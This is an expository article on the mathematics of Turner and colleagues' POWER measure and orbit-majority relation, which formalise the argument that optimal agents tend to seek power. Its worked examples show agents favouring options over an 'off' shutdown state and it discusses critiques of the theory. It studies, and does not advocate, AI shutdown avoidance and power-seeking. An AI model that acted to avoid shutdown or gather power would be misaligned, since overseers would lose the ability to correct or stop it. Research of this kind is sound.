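# Comparing the power of states by majority vote over permuted reward functions

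## Optimal value, POWER and the problem of choosing the rewards

Comparing states by majority vote is a method from the mathematical theory of decision-making. It defines what it means for an agent to have more power in one situation than in another, even when nobody knows what the agent wants. The method takes an assignment of rewards to situations, shuffles the rewards in every possible way, and counts how many of the resulting assignments favour each of the two situations.

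The method grew out of an argument about artificial intelligence. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 suggested that agents with very different goals would find many of the same things useful for reaching them, such as staying in operation and holding resources. Sceptics answered that the desire for power is a human trait that came from human history. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, tried to settle part of the argument by proof, and Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) published a later version under the same title at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The proof needed a definition of power that did not mention instincts or motives, so theirs uses only the layout of the agent's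 environment and a range of possible goals.

### A decision process without rewards

The setting is a finite Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of finite sets of states and actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached its current state.

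Such a process usually comes with a reward function, which assigns one number to each state, and the agent collects that number whenever it is in the state. Turner and colleagues leave the reward function out. The remaining structure describes only what the agent can do, and one can then combine it with any number of different reward functions.

A policy is a rule that picks one action for each state. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. Rewards beyond the next step count for almost nothing when γ is close to 0, and even distant ones count nearly in full when γ is close to 1.

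The visit distribution of a policy from a given starting state has one number for each state. That number is the total of the agent's visits to the state over an infinite run, with a visit at step t counted as γ^t. If transitions involve chance, it is the expected total. Despite the name, the numbers add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) rather than 1, because the agent is in exactly one state at every step.

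Suppose, for example, that an agent in state A must move to B or C and can never leave either. At γ = 0.9, the policy "go to B" has the visit distribution (1, 9, 0) and the policy "go to C" has (1, 0, 9). Both distributions sum to 10. If the rewards of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, going to B earns 1 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.7, and going to C earns 1 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.5.

That calculation is a dot product: multiply each entry of the visit distribution by the reward of the same state, then add. It always gives the policy's discounted total reward, because it adds up the same terms as a step-by-step calculation, only grouped by state instead of by time. The optimal value of a state is the largest such total that any policy can reach. Write F(s) for the set of all visit distributions available from state s, and r for the list of rewards. Then

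optimal value of s under r = the maximum of f · r over all f in F(s).

This formula separates the environment, which is represented entirely by F(s), from the goal, which is represented entirely by r. One can therefore change the goal without changing the set of options, as a definition of power across many goals requires.

### From optimal value to POWER

Philosophers disagree about what power is. Turner and colleagues adopt the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value measures how well an agent starting from a given state could do at one goal. To cover a range of goals, they put a probability distribution over reward functions and take the mean of the state's optimal value, which is called its average optimal value.

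They also offer a more practical way to think of it. If an agent receives a new task from time to time, drawn from a known distribution, and has enough idle time between tasks to reach any state, it should wait in the state with the highest average optimal value.

As a measure of power, though, this quantity has two faults, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out in a philosophical critique of the theory. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it already occupies, although the agent has no control over being there. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, since the visits add up to 1/(1−γ). POWER, written in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, corrects both:

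POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × the average of [optimal value of s − reward of s].

The subtraction removes the starting state's reward only at the first time step. If the agent stays in s or returns to it, the reward it receives there still counts.

After the reward at step 0 is removed, the later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1−γ). The factor (1−γ)/γ in front rescales these weights to add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards that an optimal agent collects from the next step onward, averaged again over the possible reward functions. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER, for any γ. The formula is undefined at γ = 0 and γ = 1, but Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously with γ, so its limits can serve as its values there.

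They also prove that no state's POWER can exceed the highest reward in the environment, averaged over reward functions. A state reaches this bound if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and then stay there.

An older measure called empowerment, from work by Christoph Salge and others, uses information theory to capture the same idea. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes n steps later. In a simple deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of observable states the agent can reach. Choosing n is a problem, however. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment where empowerment depends on whether n is even, so it does not converge as n grows. POWER needs no such cut-off because the discount rate determines how much each future step matters.

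POWER assumes an agent that always finds the best policy. Some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues give this example, and in an appendix they define a variant that uses the policy a limited agent would actually find. Under that variant, a state with two easily found options can score higher than a state with three options, two of which can each be reached only by one action among an astronomical number. Their main theorems use the idealised version, as does everything below unless otherwise stated.

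### The eight-state example

The paper's running example has eight states: start, off, L-in, L-top, L-bottom, R-in, R-top and R-bottom. From start, the agent has three moves. It can enter off, which represents shutdown and which it can never leave. It can also go left to L-in, the entrance of the left room, or right to R-in, the entrance of the right room. The agent cannot return to start from either room.

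From L-in the agent moves to L-top or L-bottom, and from R-in to R-top or R-bottom. In the right room it can stay in either R-top or R-bottom indefinitely, or switch between them. In the left room it can stay in L-bottom or go up to L-top, but from L-top it must come straight back down. The rooms are otherwise the same, and moves always succeed.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. One draw has a mean of 1/2. The larger of two draws has a mean of 2/3, because the chance that both fall below x is x², and the mean is the area above that curve in the unit square. These two means are enough to find the POWER of off, L-bottom and R-bottom.

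The agent can only stay at off, so it collects the reward of off at every future step. The weighted average of its future rewards is therefore that reward, and the POWER of off is 1/2.

Let b and t be the rewards of the bottom and top states. At R-bottom, staying gives an average reward of b from the next step onward, while moving to R-top and staying there gives t. Switching back and forth gives a mixture of b and t, which can't exceed the larger of them. The agent's best result is therefore the larger of b and t, and POWER is 2/3.

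L-bottom takes slightly more work. Use b and t again, now for the rewards of L-bottom and L-top. Staying gives b. The alternative is to go up and down forever, so that the agent collects t at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and b at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. After rescaling, the odd steps carry a total weight of (1−γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 1/(1+γ), and the even steps carry the rest, γ/(1+γ). Alternating is thus worth (t + γb)/(1+γ), which beats b exactly when t is larger than b. Both cases fit into one expression:

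best result from L-bottom = (the larger of b and t, plus γb) / (1+γ).

Taking the mean gives a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ). The agent gets the larger of two rewards at every other step and must take the reward of L-bottom at the steps in between.

For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, the POWER of L-bottom is greater than that of off (1/2) and less than that of R-bottom (2/3). It exceeds 1/2 by 1/(6(1+γ)) and falls short of 2/3 by γ/(6(1+γ)). An impatient agent, with γ near 0, loses almost nothing by being in the left room because it gives little weight to the forced return. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of L-bottom falls toward 7/12, halfway between the other two values.

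The corrections in the definition show up clearly in numbers:

| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | 5.00 | 50.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| L-bottom | 5.79 | 58.29 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| R-bottom | 6.50 | 66.50 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

POWER ignores the current state's reward, so two states with the same possible next states have the same POWER. From both L-in and L-bottom, the agent's next state is L-top or L-bottom, so L-in has the same POWER as L-bottom. R-in and R-top have the same POWER as R-bottom for the same reason. L-top has less POWER than L-bottom because the agent's next move from there is forced. L-top's POWER is 1/2 + γ/(6(1+γ)), or about 0.58 at γ = 0.9.

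In this environment the order of off, L-bottom and R-bottom is the same at every discount rate γ between 0 and 1, but in other environments the order of states can depend on γ. An early draft by Turner and colleagues compares a state that offers an immediate choice between two permanent destinations with a state that offers a choice among three after a one-step wait. With uniform rewards, the immediate two-way choice has a POWER of 2/3, and the delayed three-way choice has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4, which is higher only when γ is above 2/3.

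### The choice of distribution

All these figures rest on independent, uniform rewards. How much of the result comes from the environment and how much from that assumption?

The derivations also work if the uniform distribution is replaced with any other bounded one, as long as each state's reward is still drawn independently from it, with new means in place of 1/2 and 2/3. Unless the reward is constant, the larger of two draws has a higher mean than a single draw, so R-bottom ranks first and off ranks last at every γ between 0 and 1.

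The POWER ranking depends on the reward distribution treating all states alike. Suppose the distribution puts all its probability on a single reward function that gives a reward of 1 in off and 0 everywhere else. From off, the agent collects 1 at every step, so off has a POWER of 1, the highest possible value. The agent cannot reach off from L-bottom or R-bottom, so both have a POWER of 0. This reverses the ranking, even though the environment has not changed. Turner (2022) gives this example in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, and admits that "Power is sensitive to choice of distribution."

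A less extreme distribution is enough. If the seven other rewards remain independent and uniform between 0 and 1, but the reward of off is uniform between 0.9 and 1, then the POWER of off is 0.95, well above the 2/3 of R-bottom. With the other rewards unchanged, off has the highest POWER whenever its mean reward is above 2/3.

Real goals rarely give states rewards that look like identical, independent draws. A robot that earns reward for a clean floor earns it in every state where the floor is clean, so the rewards of thousands of states rise and fall together. A designer who wants a machine to accept being switched off may deliberately put a high reward there. The early draft treated identical, independent draws as the only neutral choice and required them in its definition of POWER. A result about such draws does not directly apply to the robot or the machine.

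The later version of the paper therefore allows any distribution over bounded rewards in the definition of POWER. This makes the definition more general, but it also lets whoever picks the distribution determine which state has more POWER. For the claim that R-bottom is more powerful than off to be about the environment, the comparison must not depend on a single chosen distribution. Turner and colleagues propose the orbit-majority relation, which compares two states across all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states.

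## What "most" counts

There are infinitely many reward functions, so we can't count how many favour R-bottom and how many favour off. Turner and colleagues instead group them into finite families, count within each family, and require the same option to win in every family. For single reward functions, a family contains every way of assigning one fixed list of rewards to the states.

### Permutations and orbits

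A permutation φ of the states sends each state to a state and never sends two states to the same one. Applying φ to a reward function R gives a new reward function, written φ·R, in which the state φ(s) has the reward that s had under R.

Suppose φ sends off to R-top, R-top to R-bottom and R-bottom to off, and leaves the other five states alone. If R gives 0.9 to off, 0.2 to R-top and 0.4 to R-bottom, then φ·R gives 0.9 to R-top, 0.2 to R-bottom and 0.4 to off. The environment is unchanged, but the comparison between off and R-bottom has reversed. Under R, an agent in off collects 0.9 per step and an agent in R-bottom can get at most 0.4. Under φ·R, an agent in off collects 0.4 per step and an agent in R-bottom can get at most 0.9.

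Distributions permute in the same way. If we draw a reward function from the distribution D and apply φ to it, the result is a random reward function with distribution φ·D. In the earlier distribution where off came out on top, the reward of off was uniform between 0.9 and 1, and the rewards of the other seven states were uniform between 0 and 1. A permutation that sends off to L-top gives a distribution in which the reward of L-top is uniform between 0.9 and 1 and the reward of off is uniform between 0 and 1. If D makes the rewards of two states rise and fall together, φ·D does the same for the states φ sends them to.

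The orbit of D is the set of all distinct distributions φ·D, and the orbit of a reward function is the set of its permuted versions. Eight states have 8! = 40,320 permutations, so that is the maximum size of an orbit in the eight-state example. Many orbits are far smaller, because different permutations often give the same result. The distribution with the high, narrow range has an orbit of size eight, with one element for each state that could have that range. A distribution with independent, identically distributed rewards has an orbit of size one, because relabelling the states doesn't change it.

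Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit. If some permutation turns R into R′, the reverse permutation turns R′ back into R, so the two have the same orbit.

### The definition

The orbit-majority relation is Definition 6.5 in the 2021 paper. Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities, each of which assigns a number to every distribution over reward functions, and choose a set of distributions to which the claim will apply. Then f₁ ≥most f₂ holds when, for every distribution D in that set,

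the number of D′ in the orbit of D with f₁(D′) > f₂(D′) ≥ the number of D′ in the orbit of D with f₁(D′) < f₂(D′).

To compare two states, let f₁ and f₂ be their POWER values at the same discount rate, and let the set contain all distributions over bounded rewards. The definition also works for other quantities, such as the probability that a given action is optimal.

Three operations are packed into this, and it is easy to run them together: an average, a vote, and a check of every orbit.

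A state's POWER under a distribution D′ is an average over all the reward functions that D′ might produce, so it can hide disagreement among them. For example, when rewards are independent and uniform, off has a higher reward than both R-top and R-bottom in a third of draws. But off has a POWER of 1/2 and R-bottom has a POWER of 2/3, so the whole distribution counts as a single vote for R-bottom.

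Turner and colleagues picture the elements of an orbit as voters, each of which votes for the state with strictly more POWER. If the two states have equal POWER, the element counts for neither. The size of the lead doesn't matter. In the orbit of the distribution with the high, narrow range, off wins only when that range belongs to off, by 0.95 to 0.67. When the range belongs to R-top or R-bottom, R-bottom wins by about 0.95 to 0.5. In the other five cases, R-bottom wins by 0.67 to 0.5. R-bottom therefore wins the vote 7 to 1, and the distribution that gave off more POWER is the only one in its orbit that does.

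Finally, the inequality must hold in every orbit. A large majority in one orbit cannot make up for a narrow loss in another. Some pairs of states fail this condition in both directions. The early draft compared a state that offers an immediate choice between two permanent destinations with a state that offers a choice among three after a one-step wait. Suppose that the five destinations and the waiting state are all different.

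- Put a reward of 1 on a single state and 0 on all others. The delayed choice has more POWER if the 1 falls on its waiting state or one of its three destinations, and the immediate choice has more if the 1 falls on one of its two. The delayed choice wins this orbit by 4 to 2.
- Put a reward of 0 on a single state and 1 on all others. From either state the agent can then collect 1 at every future step, unless the 0 falls on the waiting state, where the delayed agent must spend a step. The immediate choice wins this orbit by 1 to 0, with ties everywhere else.

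So neither state is ≥most the other, at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. The relation simply does not rank them.

### When the reward function is known

The relation need not involve uncertainty about the agent's goal, even though it is stated in terms of distributions. A point-mass distribution puts all its probability on a single reward function R, so there is nothing to average. Permuting it by φ gives a point mass on φ·R, so its orbit corresponds to the orbit of R.

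The definition covers all distributions over bounded rewards, including point-mass distributions. A claim that one state is ≥most another is therefore also a claim about each individual reward function and its permuted versions. Turner and colleagues stress that their results hold even if we know exactly which reward function the agent will optimise.

Point masses also make the vote easy to work out by hand.

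### R-bottom against off

Under a single reward function, the POWER of off is its own reward, and the POWER of R-bottom is the larger of the rewards of R-top and R-bottom. Neither depends on the discount rate γ, so the count depends on only three of the eight rewards.

A reward function that gives 1 to one state and 0 to all others has an orbit of eight elements, one for each state that could have the 1. If the 1 is on R-top or R-bottom, R-bottom has more POWER than off. If it is on off, off has more. If it is on start, R-in or any of the three states of the left room, the agent can't reach it from R-bottom or off, so both have a POWER of 0. That makes two votes for R-bottom, one for off and five ties. By the definition, R-bottom is ahead in this orbit, although only a quarter of the orbit strictly favours it.

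If all eight rewards are different, there are no ties and the orbit has all 40,320 elements. We can group these in threes by rotating the rewards of off, R-top and R-bottom among those three states and keeping the other five fixed. In each group, off has the largest of the three rewards exactly once, so off wins 40,320 / 3 = 13,440 votes and R-bottom wins the other 26,880.

If every state has the same reward, all permutations give the same reward function, so the orbit has one element, which is a tie. The definition requires "at least as many", so a count of 0 to 0 satisfies it.

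Reward functions that use only the values 0 and 1 lie between these cases. R-bottom wins when off has 0 and at least one of R-top and R-bottom has 1. With two rewarded states, for example, there are 28 ways to place the 1s. Off wins in the 5 placements that give one 1 to off and the other to one of the five states other than off, R-top and R-bottom. Another 21 placements give off a 0. In 10 of these, both 1s fall among those five other states, which leaves 11 wins for R-bottom. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

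| States with reward 1 | Orbit size | R-bottom ahead | Off ahead | Ties | Share strictly for R-bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 25% |
| 2 | 28 | 11 | 5 | 12 | 39% |
| 3 | 56 | 25 | 10 | 21 | 45% |
| 4 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 43% |
| 5 | 56 | 20 | 5 | 31 | 36% |
| 6 | 28 | 7 | 1 | 20 | 25% |
| 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 13% |

The last column stays below 50% even though R-bottom wins in every row and, by Proposition 6.6 of the 2021 paper, does not lose to off in any orbit.

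Because the definition requires only "at least as many", the relation can also hold in both directions at once. If the environment had a second shutdown state, swapping the rewards of the two shutdown states would turn every win for one into a win for the other, so each orbit would split evenly and each state would be ≥most the other. The two would still never tie under a reward function that gives every state a different reward.

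### What follows for every orbit

Turner and colleagues prove two short lemmas about the relation using only its definition, so the lemmas apply to any two quantities f₁ and f₂ with f₁ ≥most f₂.

According to Lemma B.2, f₁ is greater than *or equal to* f₂ for at least half of the elements in each orbit. For any orbit, let w be the number of elements in which f₁ is strictly larger, l the number in which it is strictly smaller, and t the number of ties. The definition gives w ≥ l, so the total w + l + t is at least 2l, and l is at most half of the orbit. The remaining w + t elements, in which f₁ ≥ f₂, therefore make up at least half.

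With one rewarded state, 7 of the 8 versions agree that R-bottom has at least as much POWER as off.

This lemma is weaker than the definition. In that same orbit, off has at least as much POWER as R-bottom in 6 of the 8 versions, counting the five ties, so it passes the "at least half" test even though it loses the vote 2 to 1. When ties are common, both states can pass the test, so passing it is weak evidence that a state is ahead.

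Lemma B.3 covers orbits with a single element. If at least half of such an orbit satisfies f₁ ≥ f₂, its only element does, so the majority vote reduces to an ordinary inequality. A distribution has a single-element orbit exactly when every permutation leaves it unchanged, so the lemma applies to all permutation-invariant distributions, including those with independent, identically distributed rewards.

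The lemma connects the vote with POWER. If R-bottom is ≥most off, then R-bottom has at least as much POWER as off under every permutation-invariant distribution over bounded rewards. Uniform rewards are one instance, with POWER 2/3 for R-bottom and 1/2 for off.

One identically distributed case that strictly ranks the states in the opposite order is enough to show that the relation fails. At γ = 0.5, independent uniform rewards give the immediate choice between two destinations a POWER of 0.667 and the delayed choice among three a POWER of 0.625, so the delayed choice is not ≥most the immediate one at that discount rate.

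### Counting elements or counting permutations

The definition counts distinct orbit elements. One could instead count how many of the 40,320 permutations of the states produce a version that favours R-bottom. When some rewards are equal, several permutations produce the same version, so the totals differ. Could the shares differ too?

Counting permutations instead of orbit elements doesn't change which side has the majority, because each element of an orbit comes from the same number of permutations. Let k be the number of permutations that leave R unchanged, let R′ be any element of its orbit, and pick one permutation ψ that turns R into R′. Following each of the k permutations with ψ gives k different permutations that turn R into R′. There are no others, because if φ turns R into R′, then φ followed by the reverse of ψ leaves R unchanged, so φ is one of the k permutations followed by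 ψ. Every element therefore comes from exactly k permutations, and counting permutations instead of elements multiplies every count by k.

*Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023), a statistics paper, uses a small example of this kind. The list (1, 1, 2) has six permutations but only three distinct orderings, and each ordering comes from two of the six. With one rewarded state out of eight, k is 7! = 5,040, the number of ways to shuffle the seven states with reward 0. Multiplying by k turns the vote of 2 to 1 with 5 ties into 10,080 to 5,040 with 25,200 ties, which leaves the proportions unchanged.

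The argument also works for distributions. It implies that picking a permutation uniformly at random is the same as picking an orbit element uniformly at random.

### From votes to probabilities

That consequence lets us turn the vote into a statement about probability. Suppose that R is random, with a permutation-invariant distribution. Statisticians call such a list of rewards exchangeable. Independent, identically distributed rewards are exchangeable, but so are some rewards that depend heavily on one another, such as those produced by choosing one state uniformly at random and giving it the only reward.

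One can produce any exchangeable list by drawing the values in sorted order and then shuffling them with a uniformly random permutation, as *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) describes. Equivalently, *Testing hypotheses generated by constraints* (2025) states that once we know which values appear, but not where, every element of the orbit (every distinct ordering of those values) is equally likely.

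Suppose one state is ≥most another in POWER, and the reward function comes from a permutation-invariant distribution. Given the list of values, the chance that the first state is strictly ahead is its share of the votes in that orbit, and the chance that it is strictly behind is the other state's share. The definition, applied to point masses, makes the first chance at least as large as the second. This is true for every list, so it is also true after averaging over lists. The first state is therefore at least as likely to be strictly ahead as strictly behind.

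For R-bottom against off with independent uniform rewards, the chances are 2/3 and 1/3. With a single reward of 1 on a random state, they are 1/4 and 1/8, and the two states tie with probability 5/8.

This result compares how often each state wins, whereas Lemma B.3 compares two averages, which a few very large wins can raise. Neither kind of comparison implies the other in general. Both follow from the orbit-majority relation, because it covers the permutation-invariant distribution itself as well as each reward function that the distribution might produce.

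### What the word does not mean

The orbit-majority relation compares wins with losses and ignores ties, so "most reward functions favour R-bottom" need not mean that more than half of them do, as it would in everyday English. Ties can be the largest group, as the table above shows, and can even make up nearly all cases. Suppose each state independently has a 1% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise gets 0. R-bottom is then strictly ahead about 2% of the time, off is strictly ahead about 1% of the time, and the two are equal the other 97% of the time.

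An example in a later paper has the same feature. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the relation from optimal agents to other decision rules and allows for majorities of n to one, with the 2021 definition as the case n = 1. The example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three final outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. An agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility gets a fruit in four of them and dies in two.

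Turner and Tadepalli then try a satisficing agent, which picks at random among all outcomes worth at least 3. If both fruits pass that bar, the agent certainly survives. If death and one fruit pass, it chooses between them with equal chances. The second situation arises in four of the six assignments, so the vote is 2 to 0 in favour of fruit, with four ties. "Most" holds again, this time with a third of the orbit strictly in favour. (The caption of their table puts that share at two thirds for all the decision rules in it, but the entries for satisficing come to one third.)

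"Most" also does not refer to a share of all reward functions by volume. Rewards can be any real numbers, so the space of reward functions has infinite volume and a share of it has no clear meaning. If every reward is restricted to the range from 0 to 1, the reward functions form an eight-dimensional cube. Permuting the states only relabels the cube's axes, so the uniform distribution over the cube is permutation-invariant. A state that is ≥most another is therefore strictly ahead in at least as much of the cube as it is behind.

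The reverse doesn't hold. Reward functions that give two states equal rewards together have zero volume, so they don't affect a majority by volume, and every orbit in the table consists of such reward functions. When γ is close to 1, the delayed choice among three destinations beats the immediate choice between two in about three fifths of the cube, because that is how often its three destinations include the best of the five. But it loses the orbit with a single unrewarded state by 1 to 0, so it is not ≥most the immediate choice, despite its majority by volume.

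The last misreading is to treat the vote as a forecast. In a footnote, Turner and colleagues point out that the vote gives every orbit element equal weight, though people may be more likely to specify some elements than others. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a designer has put the only reward on the off state, and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other seven states. That person should be 90% confident that the off state will come out ahead. Yet permuting the states in this belief gives an orbit of eight distributions over reward functions, and R-bottom wins the vote among them by 7 to 1. The seven votes come from beliefs the person does not hold. Thorstad similarly objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on permuted versions of them.

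## How the majority relation differs from dominance over all rewards

R-bottom wins the vote against off, although some reward functions favour off. Under a stricter comparison, one state *unanimously dominates* another when it does at least as well under every reward function. "Doing well" can mean having a high optimal value or high POWER, and the choice matters a great deal.

### The geometry of unanimity

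The optimal value of s under rewards r is the largest f · r over all visit distributions f in F(s). Each visit distribution is a point in a space with one axis per state. The convex hull of a set of points consists of the points and all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. If an agent tosses a fair coin before its first move to choose between two policies, its expected visits are the average of those of the two policies.

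A state s has at least as high an optimal value as s′ under every reward function exactly when the convex hull of F(s) contains the convex hull of F(s′).

If the hull of F(s) contains the hull of F(s′), then s does at least as well as s′ for every reward function r. This is because every f′ in F(s′) is a weighted average of visit distributions in F(s). Its total reward f′ · r is the same weighted average of their total rewards, which can't exceed the largest of them.

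For the other direction, suppose some f′ in F(s′) lies outside the hull of F(s). Let p be the point of that hull closest to f′, and take r = f′ − p as the reward function. No point q of the hull has a higher total than p under r. If one did, a small step from p towards q would stay inside the hull and come closer to f′, which contradicts the choice of p. But f′ · r exceeds p · r by the squared distance between f′ and p, so s′ does strictly better than s under r.

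Negative rewards in r make no difference. All visit distributions at a given γ have the same sum, so we can add a constant to every reward and rescale them all to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the two states.

### Optimal value never gives a unanimous verdict

With optimal value as the measure, no state unanimously dominates any other. Suppose s and s′ are different states, and s′ has a reward of 1 while every other state has 0. Let V be the most an agent can collect starting from s′. V is at least 1, because the agent collects 1 before it moves. An agent starting in s needs at least one step to reach s′, so it can collect at most γV, which is less than V. Putting the reward on s instead reverses the result.

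A state can offer more options than another and still have a lower optimal value under some reward functions. An agent in start can enter off on its first move or choose one of two other moves. If only off has a reward, equal to 1 per step, and γ = 0.9, the optimal value of off is 10 and that of start is 9. The difference is the reward that the agent in start misses at step 0.

### What POWER's correction changes

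POWER excludes the starting state's reward at step 0. Turner and colleagues show that POWER under a single reward function equals (1−γ) times the best expected optimal value of the next state, so it depends only on where the agent can go next.

A state s has at least as much POWER as s′ under every reward function if, for every action at s′, some action at s leads to the same next states with the same probabilities. An agent at s can then match whatever an agent at s′ would do first. The match doesn't have to be exact. If an agent at s′ must accept a coin toss between two next states and an agent at s can choose between them, s is still at least as good, because the better of two values is never below their average.

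Apart from such averages, the condition is also necessary. For any list of numbers v, one per state, some reward function makes these numbers the optimal values. It gives each state its own v minus γ times the best expected v on the next step. (Turner and colleagues use this construction to carry optimal policies over from one discount rate to another.) So s has at least as much POWER as s′ under every reward function exactly when, for every v, the best expected v on the next step is at least as high from s as from s′. The hull test applies again, with next-step probabilities in place of visit distributions, so s unanimously dominates s′ in POWER exactly when each next-step option at s′ is a weighted average of next-step options at s.

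In an environment where moves always succeed, it is enough to check that every possible next state of s′ is also a possible next state of s. The discount rate does not matter in this case, as long as it is strictly between 0 and 1. The comparison for the eight-state example fits in a small table.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| start | off, L-in, R-in |
| off | off |
| L-in, L-bottom | L-top, L-bottom |
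| L-top | L-bottom |
| R-in, R-top, R-bottom | R-top, R-bottom |

The start state unanimously dominates the off state, because the agent can go from start to off. L-bottom and L-in both dominate L-top. States in the same row dominate each other, since their POWER is always equal. That accounts for 7 of the 28 pairs of states.

*R-bottom* wins the majority vote against *off* but does not dominate it over all rewards. An agent in *off* can only stay there, and an agent in *R-bottom* can't go there. *Off* therefore ranks higher when it is the only state rewarded.

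### Inclusion after relabelling

R-bottom does not dominate L-bottom either, although the right room looks like the left room with one restriction removed. From L-bottom, an agent can stay there or keep moving up and down forever. From R-bottom, it can do either of these or go up and stay there. The two sets of visit distributions don't overlap because they involve different states.

Swapping L-bottom with R-bottom and L-top with R-top turns the two options at L-bottom into two of the three options at R-bottom. Turner and colleagues say that R-bottom's set of visit distributions *contains a copy* of L-bottom's. The relabelling must be an involution, meaning it swaps some pairs of states and leaves the others alone, so applying it twice changes nothing.

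According to their Proposition 6.6, a state whose set contains a copy of another state's set is ≥most that state in POWER, at every discount rate. The proof pairs off the votes. Call the swap φ, and suppose that a reward function R gives L-bottom more POWER than R-bottom. Then

POWER of R-bottom under φ·R ≥ POWER of L-bottom under R > POWER of R-bottom under R ≥ POWER of L-bottom under φ·R.

The first inequality holds because the copied options at R-bottom earn exactly as much under the swapped rewards as the originals at L-bottom earned under the old ones, and R-bottom may also have a better option. The middle inequality is the assumption. The last is the first applied to φ·R instead of R, because swapping φ·R gives back R. So φ·R favours R-bottom.

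For example, a reward of 1 on both L-bottom and L-top gives L-bottom a POWER of 1 and R-bottom a POWER of 0. After the swap, the rewards are on R-bottom and R-top, and the result is reversed. Different reward functions have different swapped versions, so each vote for L-bottom has its own matching vote for R-bottom, and R-bottom gets at least as many votes as L-bottom. The same argument holds if R is a distribution over reward functions, since averaging preserves each inequality.

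Leaving every state where it is also counts as an involution, so outright inclusion is the special case of copying that needs no relabelling.

Turner and colleagues also prove a version that removes the visit to the starting state at step 0, as POWER does. This version ranks some additional pairs, such as L-top and off. From L-top the agent must move to L-bottom, but it can then stay there, just as an agent in off stays in off. Swapping L-bottom with off turns one future into the other, so L-top is ≥most off.

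In the eight-state example, copying ranks off below each of the six states in the two rooms, and each of the three states in the left room below each of the three in the right room. These 15 pairs bring the total number of ranked pairs from 7 to 22. Each of the other six pairs consists of start and a state in one of the rooms. Copying does not rank these pairs, but it is only a sufficient condition, so the majority relation might still rank them.

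### From unanimity to majority to averages

The two relations belong to a chain of three claims about POWER, each of which implies the next.

1. s has at least as much POWER as s′ under every reward function.
2. s is ≥most s′, across all distributions over bounded rewards.
3. s has at least as much POWER as s′ under every permutation-invariant distribution over bounded rewards.

Claim 1 implies claim 2 because POWER under a distribution is the average of POWER under the reward functions it produces. If s has at least as much POWER as s′ under every reward function, it also has at least as much on average. So no distribution in any orbit gives s′ more POWER than s, and s wins or ties every majority vote.

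To get from claim 2 to claim 3, we can turn any distribution D over bounded rewards into a new one by choosing a permutation of the states uniformly at random and then drawing a reward function from the permuted version of D. Relabelling the states doesn't change this new distribution, so it is the only member of its orbit. The majority relation therefore requires s to have at least as much POWER under it. If D is already permutation-invariant, the new distribution is D itself, which gives claim 3.

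For any other D, the same construction gives a distribution under which a state's POWER is its average POWER over the orbit of D. So if s is ≥most s′, then s has at least as high an average as s′ over every orbit, even though the vote ignores the size of each win.

That conclusion depends on including distributions in the vote. If only single reward functions were included, the only ones alone in their orbits would be those that give every state the same reward, and all states tie under those. The argument would then prove nothing, and claim 3 could be false.

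A three-state environment shows how. From A, the agent must move to B. From B, it can stay or move to C, which it can never leave. Compare A with C:

- The POWER of C is the reward of C.
- If B has the higher reward, an agent in A goes to B and stays there. A is then ahead of C by the full difference between the two rewards.
- If C has the higher reward, the agent passes through B on its way to C. A is then behind, but only by (1−γ) times the difference, since the agent loses out for a single step.

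Swapping the rewards of B and C turns every win for A into a loss and every loss into a win. Every orbit of a single reward function is thus a draw, and if only these orbits counted, C would be at least as powerful as A. But A's wins are larger than its losses. If one of the three states, chosen at random, gets the only reward, C has a POWER of 1/3 and A has a POWER of (1+γ)/3, or about 0.63 at γ = 0.9. This distribution is permutation-invariant, so its orbit has only one member, and that one vote goes to A. Therefore C is not ≥most A under the full definition.

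Neither implication in the chain holds in reverse. R-bottom and off satisfy claim 2 but not claim 1. A state on a forced two-state loop and a state the agent can never leave satisfy claim 3 but not claim 2. Their POWER is equal under every permutation-invariant distribution, but the loop state loses the vote 2 to 1 over permutations of a reward function that gives one state 0 and every other state 1.

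### What the weaker relation gains and gives up

Dominance over all rewards ranks very few states in environments where choices close off other choices. For one state to dominate another, the agent must be able to reproduce from the first state every next step that the second offers. If two rooms have no door between them, neither can dominate the other, whatever their sizes. The majority relation can compare the rooms because it requires only that one have the same kinds of options as the other, and more.

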